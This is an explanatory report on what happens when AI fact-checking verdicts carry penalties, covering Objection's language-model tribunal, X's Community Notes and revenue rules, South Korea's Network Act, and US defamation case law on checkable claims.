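# What goes wrong when AI truth verdicts carry legal or institutional penalties

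## How a claim becomes a penalty

A truth verdict is a stated finding that a claim is true, false or something in between. Courts reach these verdicts in defamation suits, where one party accuses another of harming its reputation with a false statement, and professional fact-checkers publish them about speeches and viral posts. Automated fact-checking software now does much of this work, finding claims, gathering evidence and issuing verdicts with little or no human labour. On X, formerly Twitter, eight AI accounts wrote 50.3% of the public correction notes in the first three weeks of May 2026, according to Indicator's *8 AI bots now write 50% of X's Community Notes*.

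Most verdicts only provide information, but some carry a penalty. A penalty is any loss that follows from the verdict, such as a fine, damages, removal of a post, reduced reach, lost income, a lower public score, or exclusion from a service. A scheme is the arrangement that connects a claim, a verdict, a penalty and an appeal.

On April 21, 2026, Gary Baum, who writes for *The Hollywood Reporter*, received an email from a startup named Objection. Michael Sackler, a film financier and an heir to the drug company Purdue Pharma, had paid Objection to assess a sceptical article that Baum had published about him five years earlier. beSpacific's *Peter Thiel-Backed Tribunal Is Putting Journalists on Trial* reproduces part of Baum's account, which describes a web page for "Sackler v Baum (2026)" with a clock counting down to a verdict. Baum could upload evidence and suggest a reading of the allegation.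 An Objection staffer wrote that the result would also change Baum's "Honor Index", a score that the company attaches to a journalist's name. Baum replied that the magazine believed the article stood on its own.

Anyone could pay Objection $2,000 or more to start such a case, even people the article never mentioned, Salon (2026) reported. Objection's investigators then gathered evidence, and a group of large language models (the kind of AI behind chatbots) read it and returned a verdict. Objection's *Understanding the Verdict Categories* lists the possible verdicts as false, true and indeterminable. A "false" verdict lowers the author's Honor Index, and the company promised to keep the verdict and its reasoning in a permanent public record, as SAN's *This startup wants AI to police the media* noted. The founder, Aron D'Souza, closed the site in late May to rebuild it.

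Other schemes follow the same sequence as Baum's case. Someone selects a claim, a system retrieves evidence, and a model issues a verdict. A rule then turns the verdict into a penalty. The speaker may appeal before or after the penalty takes effect.

People decide which claims a model judges and what penalty follows its verdict, though the model attracts most of the attention. Objection's claims came from paying customers with a grievance. Even a flawless model would punish only one person's critics if it received only those critics' claims. The penalty rule matters as much as the choice of claims, since a speaker judged "false" can lose a few points on an index or a year's income, depending on what the rule set beforehand.

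### How an AI fact-checker reaches a verdict

X's Community Notes programme is the best-documented example. Volunteers write short notes, with a link to a source, on posts they consider misleading. Other volunteers rate the notes, and a note appears to everyone only when raters who usually disagree find it helpful. X has also allowed AI writers since September 2025, and it owns the largest of them, the Community Writer. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) describes the Community Writer in detail, including its filters.

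The software first selects posts from feeds of posts where X users have requested a note or asked the chatbot Grok, in a reply, whether the post is true. A small model then predicts whether raters would approve a note on each post and drops the posts where approval is unlikely.

Next the software must work out what a post asserts, because one post often makes several claims. In October 2025 MSNBC posted a clip of a large crowd in Boston at the "No Kings" protests. A viewer would infer that the clip was filmed in Boston, that the crowd came for the protest and that the footage is new. Evidence can support any one of these claims without settling the others. An AI account drafted a note that wrongly dated the video to 2017.

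The Community Writer's models then search for evidence. They can query the web and X, open links, and inspect images and video, but they often run into practical limits. Renée DiResta, who has studied election rumours for several cycles, built a note-writing bot for the 2026 midterms and explains in *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* (2026) that state and local government websites frequently block automated visitors. Her bot often has to wait until a journalist repeats what an election official has already made public. A new rumour may have no source at all, because somebody must first find out what happened.

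The next step is to weigh the sources. Objection ranked evidence by its closeness to the event, with court filings and emails near the top and untraceable anonymous sources at the bottom. Such a ranking helps only if the closest source is in the file. The Intercept's *The Peter Thiel Ally Who Helped Kill Gawker Wanted to Save Journalism* (2026) describes a case over a report in *The Mirror* about a death at an Amazon workplace. The evidence list included other outlets' second-hand versions but lacked the original investigation by *The Western Edge*. The Community Writer applies a narrower test to media. If a draft note alleges that a post takes a video out of context, a model compares screenshots, and the cited source must contain exactly the same footage. This test is meant to catch the kind of mistake in the Boston note.

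The software then chooses a label. For Objection, this was one of the three verdicts. The Community Writer either proposes a note or proposes none, because the post needs no correction or the sources are too thin. Language models can answer the same question differently on different tries, so the Community Writer generates several drafts and runs some of its filter questions five times. The available labels also affect the results, since software without a "cannot tell" label has to judge every doubtful claim one way or the other.

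The written reasons come last. They are useful mainly because a reader can follow the link and check, but they don't guarantee that the label is correct. CJR's *X Is Using AI Fact-Checkers* (2025) found an AI note that placed a September 2025 event after the end of Trump's presidency and cited ABC News as its source. Human raters kept the note from appearing.

The largest feed held 682,889 posts over four weeks in June 2026. The Community Writer kept 116,649 of them after the first filter, drafted notes on 76,787 and submitted notes on 8,981. Raters approved a note on 946 posts. *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (Li and Bakker, 2026) describes a separate writer with much the same steps, and raters across the political spectrum scored its notes above human notes. Both systems are judged by whether raters find their notes helpful. Helpfulness and truth usually go together, but a designer who attaches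 a penalty to a note should remember that the software learned to predict helpfulness.

### Sorting, evidence, decision

A truth verdict can play three roles. It can sort cases for people, as when DiResta's bot picks out election posts for review; an error there wastes reviewers' time or causes them to miss a case. It can serve as evidence for a human decision-maker, who considers it with the other evidence and may reject it. Or it can be the decision itself, with the penalty following automatically, as with Objection's index.

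Written rules tend to describe the AI's output as evidence, but its role in practice depends on how the human reviewers behave. X's rule on war footage shows how that role can change while the rule stays the same. In March 2026 Nikita Bier of X announced that accounts posting AI-generated videos of armed conflict without disclosure would lose their share of X's revenue for 90 days, and permanently after further violations. Flags serve as evidence, and a Community Note on a post is one of the signals that flag it to the company, as 404 Media's *X Will Stop Paying People for Sharing Unlabeled AI-Generated War Footage* reported.

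Now suppose X gives the flags to an employee who handles 300 a day and disagreed with two in the past month. Watching the video and reading the source takes several minutes, while agreeing takes a second. The employee has found that the note is nearly always right, and stops opening the video. A person still approves each suspension, and the policy still calls the note a flag. But the account's income now depends on the note, which an AI system may have written, and on the volunteers who rated it.

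A reviewer who agrees with 99 of 100 AI verdicts may be careful and working with an accurate system, or may have stopped reading. The agreement rate alone doesn't show which. An institution can find out by planting a few verdicts known to be wrong among the real ones and counting how many the reviewer catches.

Volunteers on X still read the notes they rate. They approve roughly one proposed note in ten and withhold approval from many accurate ones. There are still reasons to watch them. Miller and colleagues found that 42% of posts with an approved note had only AI-written notes. They conclude that people saw no need to write an alternative. That may be right, but the figure would be the same if nobody else had examined the claim. The Community Writer's filters also learn from past ratings, so approval can rise because the software predicts raters better, even if its notes are no more accurate.

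*Needs More Ratings* (Laprevotte, 2026) proposes publishing a note once its ratings are stronger, on several measures, than those behind earlier published notes, even if it has fewer ratings than X now requires. In a replay of X's data, the rule published 35,945 additional notes, and a separate sample of raters graded them on a par with the notes that only X's own system publishes. The change seems worthwhile if a note only adds a label under a post. But if the label also stops someone's pay, fewer people will have checked the note before that person loses income.

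### The words for error

A false positive is a true or acceptable claim that the system marks as false. The Boston note would have been a false positive if raters had approved it. A false negative is a false claim that the system lets pass. False negatives are common on X, according to EconoTimes' *NewsGuard Says X Left 93.1% of False Midterm Claims Unflagged* (2026). A false negative may not be the model's fault. DiResta recalls that people and AI systems both submitted corrections to claims that officials had rigged the Los Angeles mayoral count, but none of the corrections cleared the rating process.

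The base rate is the share of checked claims that are false. It depends on which claims a scheme checks, and it falls as the scheme checks more widely. The Community Writer's largest feed holds about 57 times as many posts as its smallest, but only about three times as many that earned an approved note from a human writer, a rough proxy for posts that need correction.

Precision is the share of claims marked false that are actually false, and it falls as false claims become rarer, even when the model stays the same. If one claim in a hundred is false, a checker that wrongly marks one true claim in a hundred will accuse about as many truthful speakers as untruthful ones. A speaker can therefore learn little from "99% accurate" about whether a particular accusation is sound. Miller and colleagues set stricter thresholds for feeds where false claims are rarer.

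Setting the threshold for a penalty means choosing a standard of proof, which is how sure the decision-maker must be before imposing one. Courts in the English tradition generally require a claim to be more likely true than not in civil cases, and proof beyond reasonable doubt in criminal cases. A model can attach a confidence score to its verdict, but the system's designer must still decide how many wrongly punished speakers are too many.

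### Why a penalty changes the stakes

Chatbots also get facts wrong. During the 2026 war with Iran, Grok told users that AI-made images of the fighting were real, according to Channels TV. Those users had asked for the answer, and they could doubt it, ask again or look elsewhere. The risk to them was believing something false.

When a wrong verdict carries a penalty, the penalty falls on someone who did not ask for the verdict, and it takes effect whether or not anybody believes the verdict. The burden shifts to the speaker, who must find evidence, meet a deadline and persuade someone to undo the result. Baum had to decide how to answer for a five-year-old article because someone outside the magazine's editorial process had paid a fee. Some speakers who see this happen will leave true things unsaid.

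The two kinds of error are not fully separate, however. Only some X users could see the Boston draft, and raters never approved it, but screenshots spread. Senator Ted Cruz relied on the false date in a post that has since disappeared, and MSNBC faced public accusations of manipulation. No rule imposed that harm, but a scheme whose drafts are visible can punish people before it reaches a verdict.

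### The case for such schemes

The people who build these schemes are responding to real problems, most obviously the volume of posts. The Community Writer's largest feed takes in some 24,000 posts a day, far more than human fact-checkers could examine, and the number of fact-checkers is under pressure. *The future of fact-checking in the algorithmic society* (Stremlau, Mota and Gonzalez, 2026) attributes the turn to AI partly to deep funding cuts since early 2025. R Street Institute's *Fact Checking in the Age of AI* argues enthusiastically that software makes checking so much cheaper that ordinary people could have claims examined that no newsroom would ever reach, though it still wants people to supply the nuance.

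Valérie Bélair-Gagnon, a journalism scholar writing on Balkinization, considers the same economics and argues that platforms choose AI moderation because it is scalable and cheap, not because it is the most accurate. The two positions are compatible, because a cheap check can be better than no check but worse than the one it replaced. Which comparison applies depends on whether anyone was checking before.

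Speed is a stronger argument, at least for corrections. According to figures collected by Laprevotte, notes on X appear on average 26 hours after the post, when most of its audience has already seen it, and during the 2022 US midterms the median professional fact-check came four days after a false narrative first surfaced. When the Community Writer, an AI, and another writer both propose a note on a post, the AI is first 60% of the time. But supporters sometimes apply this argument too broadly. A label or a cut in reach has to come early to limit the spread, whereas a fine or a loss of income does nothing to stop a post that has already spread, so it can wait a week for a careful reader.

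The remaining option is to sue, which is slow and very expensive. City AM's *Meet the startup backed by Peter Thiel* puts the cost of the lawsuit that bankrupted the gossip site Gawker at $10 million, which the billionaire Thiel paid. Objection's home page carried the line "Almost no one can afford to challenge them", referring to published allegations. That is a fair complaint for a private person whom a newspaper has wronged, and Objection's fee of a few thousand dollars is far less than the cost of a lawsuit. But a wealthy complainant can also afford to file repeatedly, and each journalist must still find the time to answer. In an interview quoted by Talking Biz News, D'Souza described the ideal customer as someone like Sackler, with "low distribution but high wealth".

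## Schemes that exist or have been proposed

Objection, X and South Korea differ greatly in who issues verdicts, how much of the work software does, what consequences a verdict has, and who can contest it.

### Objection

Smith (2026), in *New Peter Thiel-backed venture lets anyone fight the press like a billionaire*, put the price of a case at $2,000 to $15,000. The Intercept found prices from $2,500 to $5,000 on different parts of Objection's website. Complainants could spend more to attract investigators, according to Objection's own overview. The company also opened cases itself. It listed the Amazon case as "The Public v. Hannah Broughton", after the *Mirror* journalist who had repeated another outlet's report.

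According to Objection's *The Process & Outcomes*, the company checked that the filing was complete and notified the author, who could acknowledge the complaint, respond to it or offer to correct the statement. It then matched investigators to the case, both sides submitted evidence, and the "AI Tribunal" ruled. Here & Now's *Objection* (2026) reported that the email Baum received included the sentence "Someone has filed an objection against something you wrote." The Intercept describes a process that both the complainant and the journalist had to accept, but the published steps include no request for consent, and Baum never asked for the clock on the case page.

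The investigators' seniority depended on the fee. D'Souza told Smith that a $15,000 case might get a former CIA or FBI agent. In the Amazon case the site listed the investigator only as "anonymous". D'Souza explained to The Intercept that somebody rich might try to bribe a named investigator, and that the company would publish the name once the case ended. The worry is reasonable, but the journalist had to answer an investigator whose independence nobody outside the company could check until the verdict was out. Gideon Benaim, a media lawyer whom Smith interviewed, wanted to know how Objection chose its investigators and what standards governed their work.

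Objection's *Evidence & Standards* admits official records, peer-reviewed research, verifiable datasets, credible investigative reporting and first-hand testimony recorded in a structured voice deposition. It excludes anything unsourced or unverifiable. A party who submitted fabricated or AI-generated evidence lost the case at once. Read literally, that rule would make a journalist lose for uploading a machine-made transcript of a real interview.

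The low rank of anonymous sources did more to bias the outcome than any choice of model. If a reporter writes, on the word of two employees, that a factory hides injuries, the company can upload its official injury log. The log ranks near the top because it is a primary document, even though the article claims that the log is wrong. The reporter can raise the employees' rank only by identifying them. Franz Wild, who edits the Bureau of Investigative Journalism, told Smith that Objection might misjudge such claims unless reporters handed over information that could endanger their sources, which courts do not generally demand. D'Souza replied that anonymous sources sometimes speak truth to power but also give journalists a pretext for allegations that nobody can test. Both points are true, but a ranking fixed in advance settles the conflict the same way in every case.

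Five language models then read the file. According to Smith, they included versions of ChatGPT, Claude, Mistral and Grok, and another "judicial" AI supervised them. Each model voted "true", "false" or "insufficient evidence" on the balance of probabilities, and Objection's software tallied the votes into one verdict. Voting helps when the voters make different mistakes. If each of five models chose correctly between true and false 80% of the time, and their errors were independent, a majority would be right about 94% of the time. But Objection's models all read the same file, so when an investigator left out the original report, as in the Amazon case, all five lacked it and voting could not correct the omission.

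Objection described its standard of proof as 51%. A model that estimated a 55% chance of falsehood could vote "false", and if the other models agreed, the journalist would lose standing on a finding with a 45% chance of being wrong. Civil courts use the same threshold, but a defamation claimant usually has to prove more than falsehood, such as harm to reputation.

By late April the company had issued verdicts on two cases, both of which it had created as demonstrations. It judged false a claim by the blogger Candace Owens that Brigitte Macron is a man. It also judged false a 2021 CNN claim that the podcaster Joe Rogan had promoted a "horse dewormer, Ivermectin" against Covid-19, because Rogan had discussed the version that doctors prescribe to people. Vets do give ivermectin to horses, so a careful reader might call CNN's wording misleading, but the models had no label for that. Sackler's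 complaint was even harder to judge. It concerned a quotation in which Chuck Collins of the Institute for Policy Studies described Sackler as "seeking an identity makeover" through an ethical investment firm. The quotation interprets Sackler's motives, and court filings or emails are unlikely to settle whether Collins was right.

The verdicts had no legal force. D'Souza expected them to carry as much authority as a newspaper article, and compared the planned Honor Index to the Michelin Guide and to university league tables. Restaurants and universities never agreed to be ranked either, but the rankings still affect them. Either party could appeal a verdict, but only on grounds of new evidence, an error in reasoning or a procedural impropriety. The published steps do not specify a separate body to hear appeals.

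The notice that replaced Objection's site referred to "an epistemic and primary sourced future" and gave no date for a relaunch. D'Souza told The Intercept that customers had asked for more complex investigations and were willing to pay much more for them. If the rebuilt service meets that demand, it will move further from the ordinary person the original home page promised to help.

### X's revenue rules

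In October 2023, X added a financial penalty to its existing Community Notes system by making any post that a note had corrected ineligible for a share of advertising revenue (Hetzner, 2023, *Elon Musk threatens to demonetize X creators who spread verifiable falsehoods*). Only people wrote notes at the time. AI accounts now write about half of them, so a language model can draft the note that costs a creator the income from a post.

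Volunteers still decide whether a note appears, so under the 2023 rule their ratings also determine whether the post's author is paid for it. The rule doesn't have an X employee consider anything else, such as whether the author made an honest mistake. An author who thinks a note is wrong can ask for more ratings, but still has to persuade the volunteers. The author does, however, keep the income from other posts.

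X's March 2026 rule on AI-generated war footage penalizes the whole account. Engadget's *X to require AI labels on armed conflict videos from paid creators* (2026) reports that it applies only to armed conflict videos from creators enrolled in revenue sharing. 404 Media noted that accounts can keep sharing the footage and lose only the right to earn from it. A creator breaks the rule by failing to disclose that AI made the video, whether or not the caption is true, so strictly speaking the rule doesn't punish falsehood.

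X relies on two kinds of flag. The first is a Community Note, but these notes correct many things besides AI generation. A genuine video from an earlier war, with a note giving its real date, would raise the same flag as a synthetic one, so somebody at X has to notice the difference. The second flag comes from metadata, the hidden information that some AI tools write into a file, or from similar signals. Software can read metadata without any volunteer voting, but a screen recording usually discards the original file's metadata, so the check is better at catching careless creators than determined ones. It may also catch a person who used an AI tool to sharpen real footage.

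X can stop a creator's pay for three months on a low standard of proof, before hearing the creator's side. Its *Creator Revenue Sharing* help page allows suspension when the company has evidence that an account "may have violated" its rules. Creators who are confident of their case can then appeal.

X has since replaced the programme behind both rules. It ended revenue sharing for earnings after September 7, 2026, and began taking applications for the replacement on September 8. Under X's *Original Content Rewards Program*, an account whose monetization is paused for an earlier violation cannot enrol. A creator suspended for 90 days on August 1 would therefore have missed both the last weeks of the old programme and the opening of the new one. The March announcement mentioned only the 90 days. Designers of penalties often overlook the losses that other rules add.

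### South Korea's Network Act

South Korea has gone furthest in writing penalties for online falsehood into law. Its amended Network Act, which regulates online services, took effect on July 7, 2026. The Act defines "false or manipulated" information as content that is wholly or partly untrue, or that has been altered so that audiences take it for fact (Jung 2026, *Korea's 'fake news' law is in force*). Courts and platforms apply that definition with different powers.

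Courts can award damages of up to five times the actual harm against people who post as a business, according to the law firm Shin & Kim (2026). This applies only to posters who published at least three other items in the previous three months, earned revenue from them, and have either 100,000 subscribers or an average of 100,000 monthly views. The claimant must also show that the poster spread the falsehood intentionally. If all this is established, a YouTuber who causes a proven loss of 20 million won could owe 100 million won. Public-interest reporting is exempt if the outlet had reasonable grounds to believe what it published, though a court decides whether the exemption applies.

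According to BKL's *Partial Amendment to the Enforcement Decree of the Network Act* (2026), the regulator can impose a surcharge of up to 1 billion won (about $660,000) on a commercial poster who distributes, at least twice, information that a court has already found illegal or false in a final judgment. Edaily reported that the surcharge falls on the poster, not the platform. 안 (2026), in *네이버·카카오·구글·디시인사이드 등 8곳, 허위조작정보 대상*, quotes the government as saying that, out of regard for free expression, the final finding is left to a court rather than an agency.

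Software could still help here by searching for posts that repeat a judged claim. Recognizing a repeated claim is easier than checking whether a new one is true, but it is not trivial, because a post that quotes a false claim to rebut it contains the same words.

The drafters also expected powerful people to misuse the damages rule. If a court finds that a plaintiff sued to suppress scrutiny of a public figure, it must publicize the dismissal. The decree's list of public figures includes election candidates, party leaders, the heads of media companies and the controlling shareholders of large business groups, but not entertainers. Publicity may embarrass a politician, but by then the defendant has already paid for a defence.

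#### What the platforms must do

Platforms make many more decisions than courts do, with lighter consequences. The duties apply to services with at least a million daily users where users share information with each other. The regulator, the Korea Media and Communications Commission, has designated nine operators, including the Korean companies Naver and Kakao as well as Google, Meta, X and TikTok. Anyone may report a post, but must give a name, contact details, the post's location, reasons and supporting material.

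If the post breaks the platform's policy, the platform may delete it, block it or close the account. If the facts are hard to establish, it may rely on an outside fact-checking organisation's decision. It must then tell both the complainant and the poster what it decided and why, and that they have six months to object and can seek mediation. At least twice a year, the platform publishes a report on how it handled complaints. The regulator plans to require fact-checkers to follow the code of the International Fact-Checking Network, an association that sets standards for the profession. Critics fear political pressure on the fact-checkers because a state-backed centre supports them. The regulator replies that the government does not intervene in their choice of topics or their findings.

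Naver, Kakao and several other Korean services belong to the Korea Internet Self-Regulatory Organization (KISO), a private body that wrote a common guideline for them. KISO (2026) tells members to judge a post by the truth of its central message in context, not by a single wrong detail. The guideline excludes opinions, minor errors, unsettled scientific disputes, obvious fiction, private messages and email. Members who can't decide may send the case to a special committee. They may also refuse reports that come from automated tools or from organised campaigns against a particular speaker. This is a sensible protection against a flood of complaints, since a language model can produce a plausible report for every post that a politician dislikes.

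*Two Months Since the False and Manipulated Information Act Took Effect* (Lee, 2026) lists three conditions a post must meet before the committee can act. The post must be false or manipulated. The poster must have known this and meant to cause harm or gain an unfair advantage. The post must also infringe somebody's personal or property rights, or the public interest. An AI fact-checker's verdict bears only on whether the post is false, so it cannot establish what the poster knew or intended.

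The first cases show how much the other tests matter. Platforms sent the committee 27 posts after July 7. Four dropped out during the review, and the committee cleared the remaining 23. Nineteen of the 27 were product information, reviews or promotions rather than political posts, including reviews of restaurants and cosmetic procedures. One accommodation listing used a photograph of a luxury hotel lobby abroad in place of its own. The committee accepted that some posts were false or manipulated but found no proof of intent or harm. A scheme that penalized every false post would have punished the people who posted them.

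The committee reached its first positive findings on September 22, when it judged three of 11 further posts to be false or manipulated. 변 (2026) describes them in *KISO 허위조작정보 조치 사례 나왔다*. One advertised clay beds by claiming that South Korea leads the world in tuberculosis and that concrete underfloor heating is the cause. Another passed off photographs of a different company's work as the advertiser's own. The third used an AI-generated newspaper page to distort the history of the May 18 democracy movement of 1980. KISO asked its members to delete the posts or block access to them.

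Three of the 34 posts decided in the two rounds met the tests, or about 9%. That isn't the base rate for reported posts in general, because platforms send the committee only the cases they find difficult. The platforms' own decisions, which are likely far more numerous, will appear only in their half-yearly reports.

KISO's decisions bind its members by agreement, not by law, and each member chooses whether to delete a post, reduce its visibility, add a warning label or limit its monetization. Google applies its own policy to YouTube, and some in the Korean industry complain that domestic platforms face stricter rules as a result. The National Assembly's research service doubts that a private body can keep judging posts one by one, and has suggested a separate law. Hwang Yong-seok, a media scholar on the committee, worries that the arrangement gives platforms the power to decide what is true.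 The committee's chair, Kim Min-ho, wants lawmakers to define intent, infringement and public interest more precisely. More than 100 days after the law took effect, it was still unclear to many who faces the higher damages, according to 백 (2026), in *'알쏠달쏭 허위조작정보' 인정된 사례 보니*.

In the first cases, AI was used to make the fake newspaper page, and a human committee judged it. The committee also held that an AI-generated image counts as manipulated information only if it has a deceptive appearance that would lead users to mistake it for fact. Under X's rule on war footage, by contrast, an undisclosed AI video is a violation even if it deceives nobody.

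Platforms could still use AI verdicts. The duties that BKL and Shin & Kim describe concern reporting, notice and publication, and none requires a person to read the post. A platform could let a model decide which reported posts break its policy, send the notices automatically, and involve staff only when someone objects. An outside fact-checker could also use a model to prepare the finding on which the platform relies. In either case, the poster would receive a notice with reasons but might not learn that no person had examined the claim.

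### Official AI tools beside criminal laws

In Thailand and Malaysia, the government checks claims and the criminal law punishes some false ones. Thailand's digital ministry opened an Anti-Fake News Center in 2019. Its staff use software to scan social media for suspicious claims, ask the responsible ministry or agency whether a claim is correct, and publish the answer. Separately, section 14 of the Computer Crime Act allows up to five years in prison for putting certain kinds of false data online, including false data likely to harm national security or cause public panic.

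Malaysia uses AI more directly to judge whether claims are true. In January 2025 its communications regulator launched AIFA, the Artificial Intelligence Fact-check Assistant, a WhatsApp chatbot that users can ask whether a message is true. A month later, amendments to the Communications and Multimedia Act raised the maximum penalty under section 233 to two years in prison and a fine of 500,000 ringgit. The offences in that section include posting false content with an intent such as to annoy, threaten or harass. The chatbot sends its reply to the person who asked, and a conviction still requires an investigation, a prosecutor and a court.

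The link between tool and penalty is therefore informal in both countries, which makes it harder to observe. An investigator can look up the official answer before deciding which posts to pursue. If the claim is about the government, that answer comes from an interested party. A defendant can challenge the evidence presented in court, but has no obvious way to challenge the search that brought the post to an investigator's attention.

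### Whether an AI verdict is ever enough

Under these laws, any fine, damages or prison sentence depends on a court's finding, so an AI verdict alone cannot bring one. Objection did let the models' vote decide, and it needed no law to do so because its penalty was a public record and a lower score. A designer looking for automatic penalties should start with private rules. A platform's terms can take away a creator's income without a hearing, which may hurt a full-time creator more than a modest fine.

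| Scheme | Who issues the verdict | Where AI enters | What follows | Who can contest it, and how |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objection (April to May 2026) | Five language models, by vote | Issues the verdict; people gather the evidence | Permanent public record; a "false" verdict lowers the Honor Index | Either party, on new evidence, faulty reasoning or improper procedure |
| X, corrected posts (2023) | Volunteer raters | AI accounts write many of the notes | The post earns no revenue | The author, by asking for more ratings |
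| X, undisclosed AI war video (March 2026) | X, after a note or a metadata flag | Drafts some notes; software reads metadata | 90 days without revenue, then permanent exclusion | The creator, by appeal after suspension |
| South Korea, platforms (July 2026) | The platform, sometimes relying on fact-checkers or KISO | No set role; the listed duties leave room for it | Deletion, blocking, reduced reach or limits on income | Complainant or poster, within six months; mediation |
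| South Korea, courts (July 2026) | A court | No set role | Up to five times the loss; surcharge of up to 1 billion won for repeating a judged falsehood | The parties, in court |
| Thailand | Government agencies for the label; a court for the offence | Software finds claims to check | Public label; up to five years in prison on conviction | The defendant, in court |
| Malaysia | AIFA for the user's question; a court for the offence | Answers users directly | Information for the user; up to two years in prison and a fine on conviction | The defendant, in court |

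## Deciding which claims can be judged true or false

Sackler's complaint to Objection depended on whether Collins was right about an "identity makeover", and no document could settle that. American courts have a test for statements like this in defamation cases. Nobody can win damages for a newspaper's statement on a matter of public concern unless the statement can be proved false.

The leading case, *Milkovich v. Lorain Journal Co.* (1990), arose from a brawl at an Ohio high school wrestling meet in 1974. The state athletic association held a hearing, put the home team on probation and censured its coach, Michael Milkovich. A judge later overturned the team's punishment, and the next day a sports columnist wrote that Milkovich had lied under oath. Milkovich sued for defamation, but Ohio's courts decided that the column was opinion, partly because it ran on the sports page under the columnist's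 name. The U.S. Supreme Court reversed them after nearly 15 years of litigation. It refused to exempt opinion as a category from defamation law and asked instead whether evidence could prove the accusation false. It concluded that a jury could decide this by comparing what Milkovich told the association with what he later told the judge.

Adding the words "in my opinion" therefore does not protect a speaker. "In my opinion John Jones is a liar" implies that the speaker knows of a lie, and that can be checked. The court contrasted this with accusing Mayor Jones of "abysmal ignorance" for accepting the teachings of Marx and Lenin, which no evidence could prove false. The court took the test from a 1986 case, *Philadelphia Newspapers v. Hepps*, which also required the person suing to prove falsity and accepted that some false statements would go unpunished because nobody could prove them false.

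In *Gertz v. Robert Welch* (1974), the U.S. Supreme Court wrote that there is "no such thing as a false idea", and for years defendants argued that this protected anything they called opinion. The Court rejected that reading in *Milkovich*. *Gertz* is more useful to a designer for its other argument, that the law has to tolerate some falsehood because punishing honest mistakes makes people cautious about saying true things.

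Courts also protect exaggeration that no reasonable reader would take literally. When a local paper reported that people at public meetings had described a developer's negotiating position as "blackmail", the Supreme Court held that even a careless reader would recognise the word as an insult. Software that took the word literally would treat it as an accusation of a crime and mark it false. A filter that relied on phrasing would do no better. If it exempted every sentence beginning with "I think", it would miss accusations of perjury worded that way and still send other insults to the fact-checker.

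The test has a limit when it is used in software. A court can compel witnesses and spend years on one sentence, whereas the Community Writer has only what its search returns. A claim may be provable in principle but depend on evidence that a scheme can't get. The reporter's claim that a factory hides injuries is an example, because two employees whom the reporter can't name have the proof.

### When the fact-check is itself an opinion

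John Stossel, a journalist with more than a million followers on Facebook, posted a video in September 2020 about that year's California fires. In it, he argued that bad policies had done more than the warmer climate to cause the fires. Facebook put a "Missing Context" label on the video, with a link to an article on Climate Feedback, a website run by the French non-profit Science Feedback. The article stated the claim under review as "Forest fires are caused by poor management. Not by climate change" and called it misleading. In April 2021 a second Stossel video, on climate "alarmists", received the label "Partly False". Stossel sued Facebook's parent company, Meta, and Science Feedback for defamation.

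The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California dismissed *Stossel v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* (2022). It held that both labels expressed a reviewer's subjective judgment of the videos, and that calling the process a "fact-check" did not make the result a statement of objective fact. It also gave weight to the linked articles, which set out the reviewers' reasons. Stossel did not identify a false fact in either article.

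The decision makes sense as protection for critics, because without it anyone who disliked a review could sue the reviewer. But the labels had consequences that a bad review does not have. Facebook's published rules reduced the reach of posts rated "False", "Altered" or "Partly False", and pages that repeatedly shared "False" or "Altered" posts could lose the ability to earn money. Stossel alleged that advertising revenue fell by nearly half, from about $10,000 a month, after the second label. According to the complaint, Facebook also told Stossel that the first video was reaching fewer people because of its "Missing Context" rating, although the published rules did not list that rating among those that reduced reach.

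A speaker can lose income because of a label and be unable to get a court to decide whether the label is correct, because the court regards it as impossible to prove true or false. Designers can check for this problem before launch by asking their lawyers how they would defend each label in court. If the lawyers would defend a label as opinion, it may be useful under a post, but a penalty based on it punishes people for a reviewer's opinion.

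The ruling comes from one federal trial court and concerned two labels from the middle of Facebook's scale. A court might treat an unexplained "False" on a checkable claim differently. Eric Goldman, a law professor who has followed many such suits, argues in *Facebook Defeats Lawsuit Over Its Fact-Checking Explanations* (2022) that platforms have a reason to explain their labels less, because even a lawsuit they win is expensive. In Stossel's case, though, the detailed articles helped the defendants win. People who face a penalty also need those details more than ordinary readers do.

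Stossel's main objection to the first label is also relevant to automated schemes. The video said that climate had "made things worse" but was not the main cause of the fires. The article, which responded to several Facebook posts, rebutted the cruder claim that climate was not a cause at all. The court thought a reviewer could reasonably interpret the video as making that claim. That may be enough for a label, but before imposing a penalty, the scheme should quote the speaker's own sentence and judge that, because software that attaches one verdict to thousands of similar posts will often treat "not the main cause" as "not a cause".

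### How often human checkers agree

If a claim is fit for a verdict, two careful checkers working separately should reach the same one. Several researchers have tested this by comparing published fact-checks. PolitiFact rates statements on a six-point scale, from "True" through "Half True" and "Mostly False" to "Pants on Fire". *The Washington Post*'s Fact Checker gives one to four Pinocchios, with more for worse distortions.

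Chloe Lim collected PolitiFact's and the *Post*'s checks of presidential and vice-presidential candidates from January 2014 to the 2016 election. Poynter (2017), the journalism institute, reported the counts from an early draft of the study: 1,135 checks by PolitiFact, 240 by the *Post*, and about 71 that covered the same or a comparable statement. The published version, *Checking how fact-checkers check* (Lim, 2018), found that only about one statement in ten had been checked by both outlets. They agreed fairly well on obvious truths and outright falsehoods, but much less in the range of "Half True" and "Mostly False".

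Lim's draft expressed the agreement as a Cohen's kappa of 0.52, according to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *Checking how fact-checkers check*. Kappa corrects for the agreement that two people would reach by luck. Suppose two checkers each judge 100 claims and give the same verdict on 70. If each had flipped a coin, they would have matched on about 50. That leaves 50 claims on which they could do better than luck, and they did better on 20, so kappa is 20 divided by 50, or 0.40. The general formula is

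κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. The correction for chance matters most when nearly every claim gets the same verdict. If two checkers each mark 90% of claims false, they will agree by chance on 82% of them (0.9 × 0.9 plus 0.1 × 0.1), so an observed agreement of 90% gives a kappa of 0.44. Fact-checkers' verdicts are often this unbalanced because they choose claims that look suspicious. To interpret a 90% agreement rate, a designer therefore needs to know what share of the claims the checkers marked false.

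Lim's draft also reported that 14 of 70 statements had received completely opposite ratings, which led to some headlines claiming that fact-checkers cannot agree on what is true. Poynter pointed out that the figure came from cutting both scales in half, which put "Half True" on the true side and "Mostly False" on the other, so neighbouring ratings became opposites. On the full five-step scale, neither outlet rated a statement false or nearly false if the other had rated it entirely true. Glenn Kessler, who ran the *Post*'s column, said the line between two and three Pinocchios was fuzzy. Researchers can tolerate a fuzzy line, but a penalty rule also cuts the scale in two, and a person rated just below the cut is penalized.

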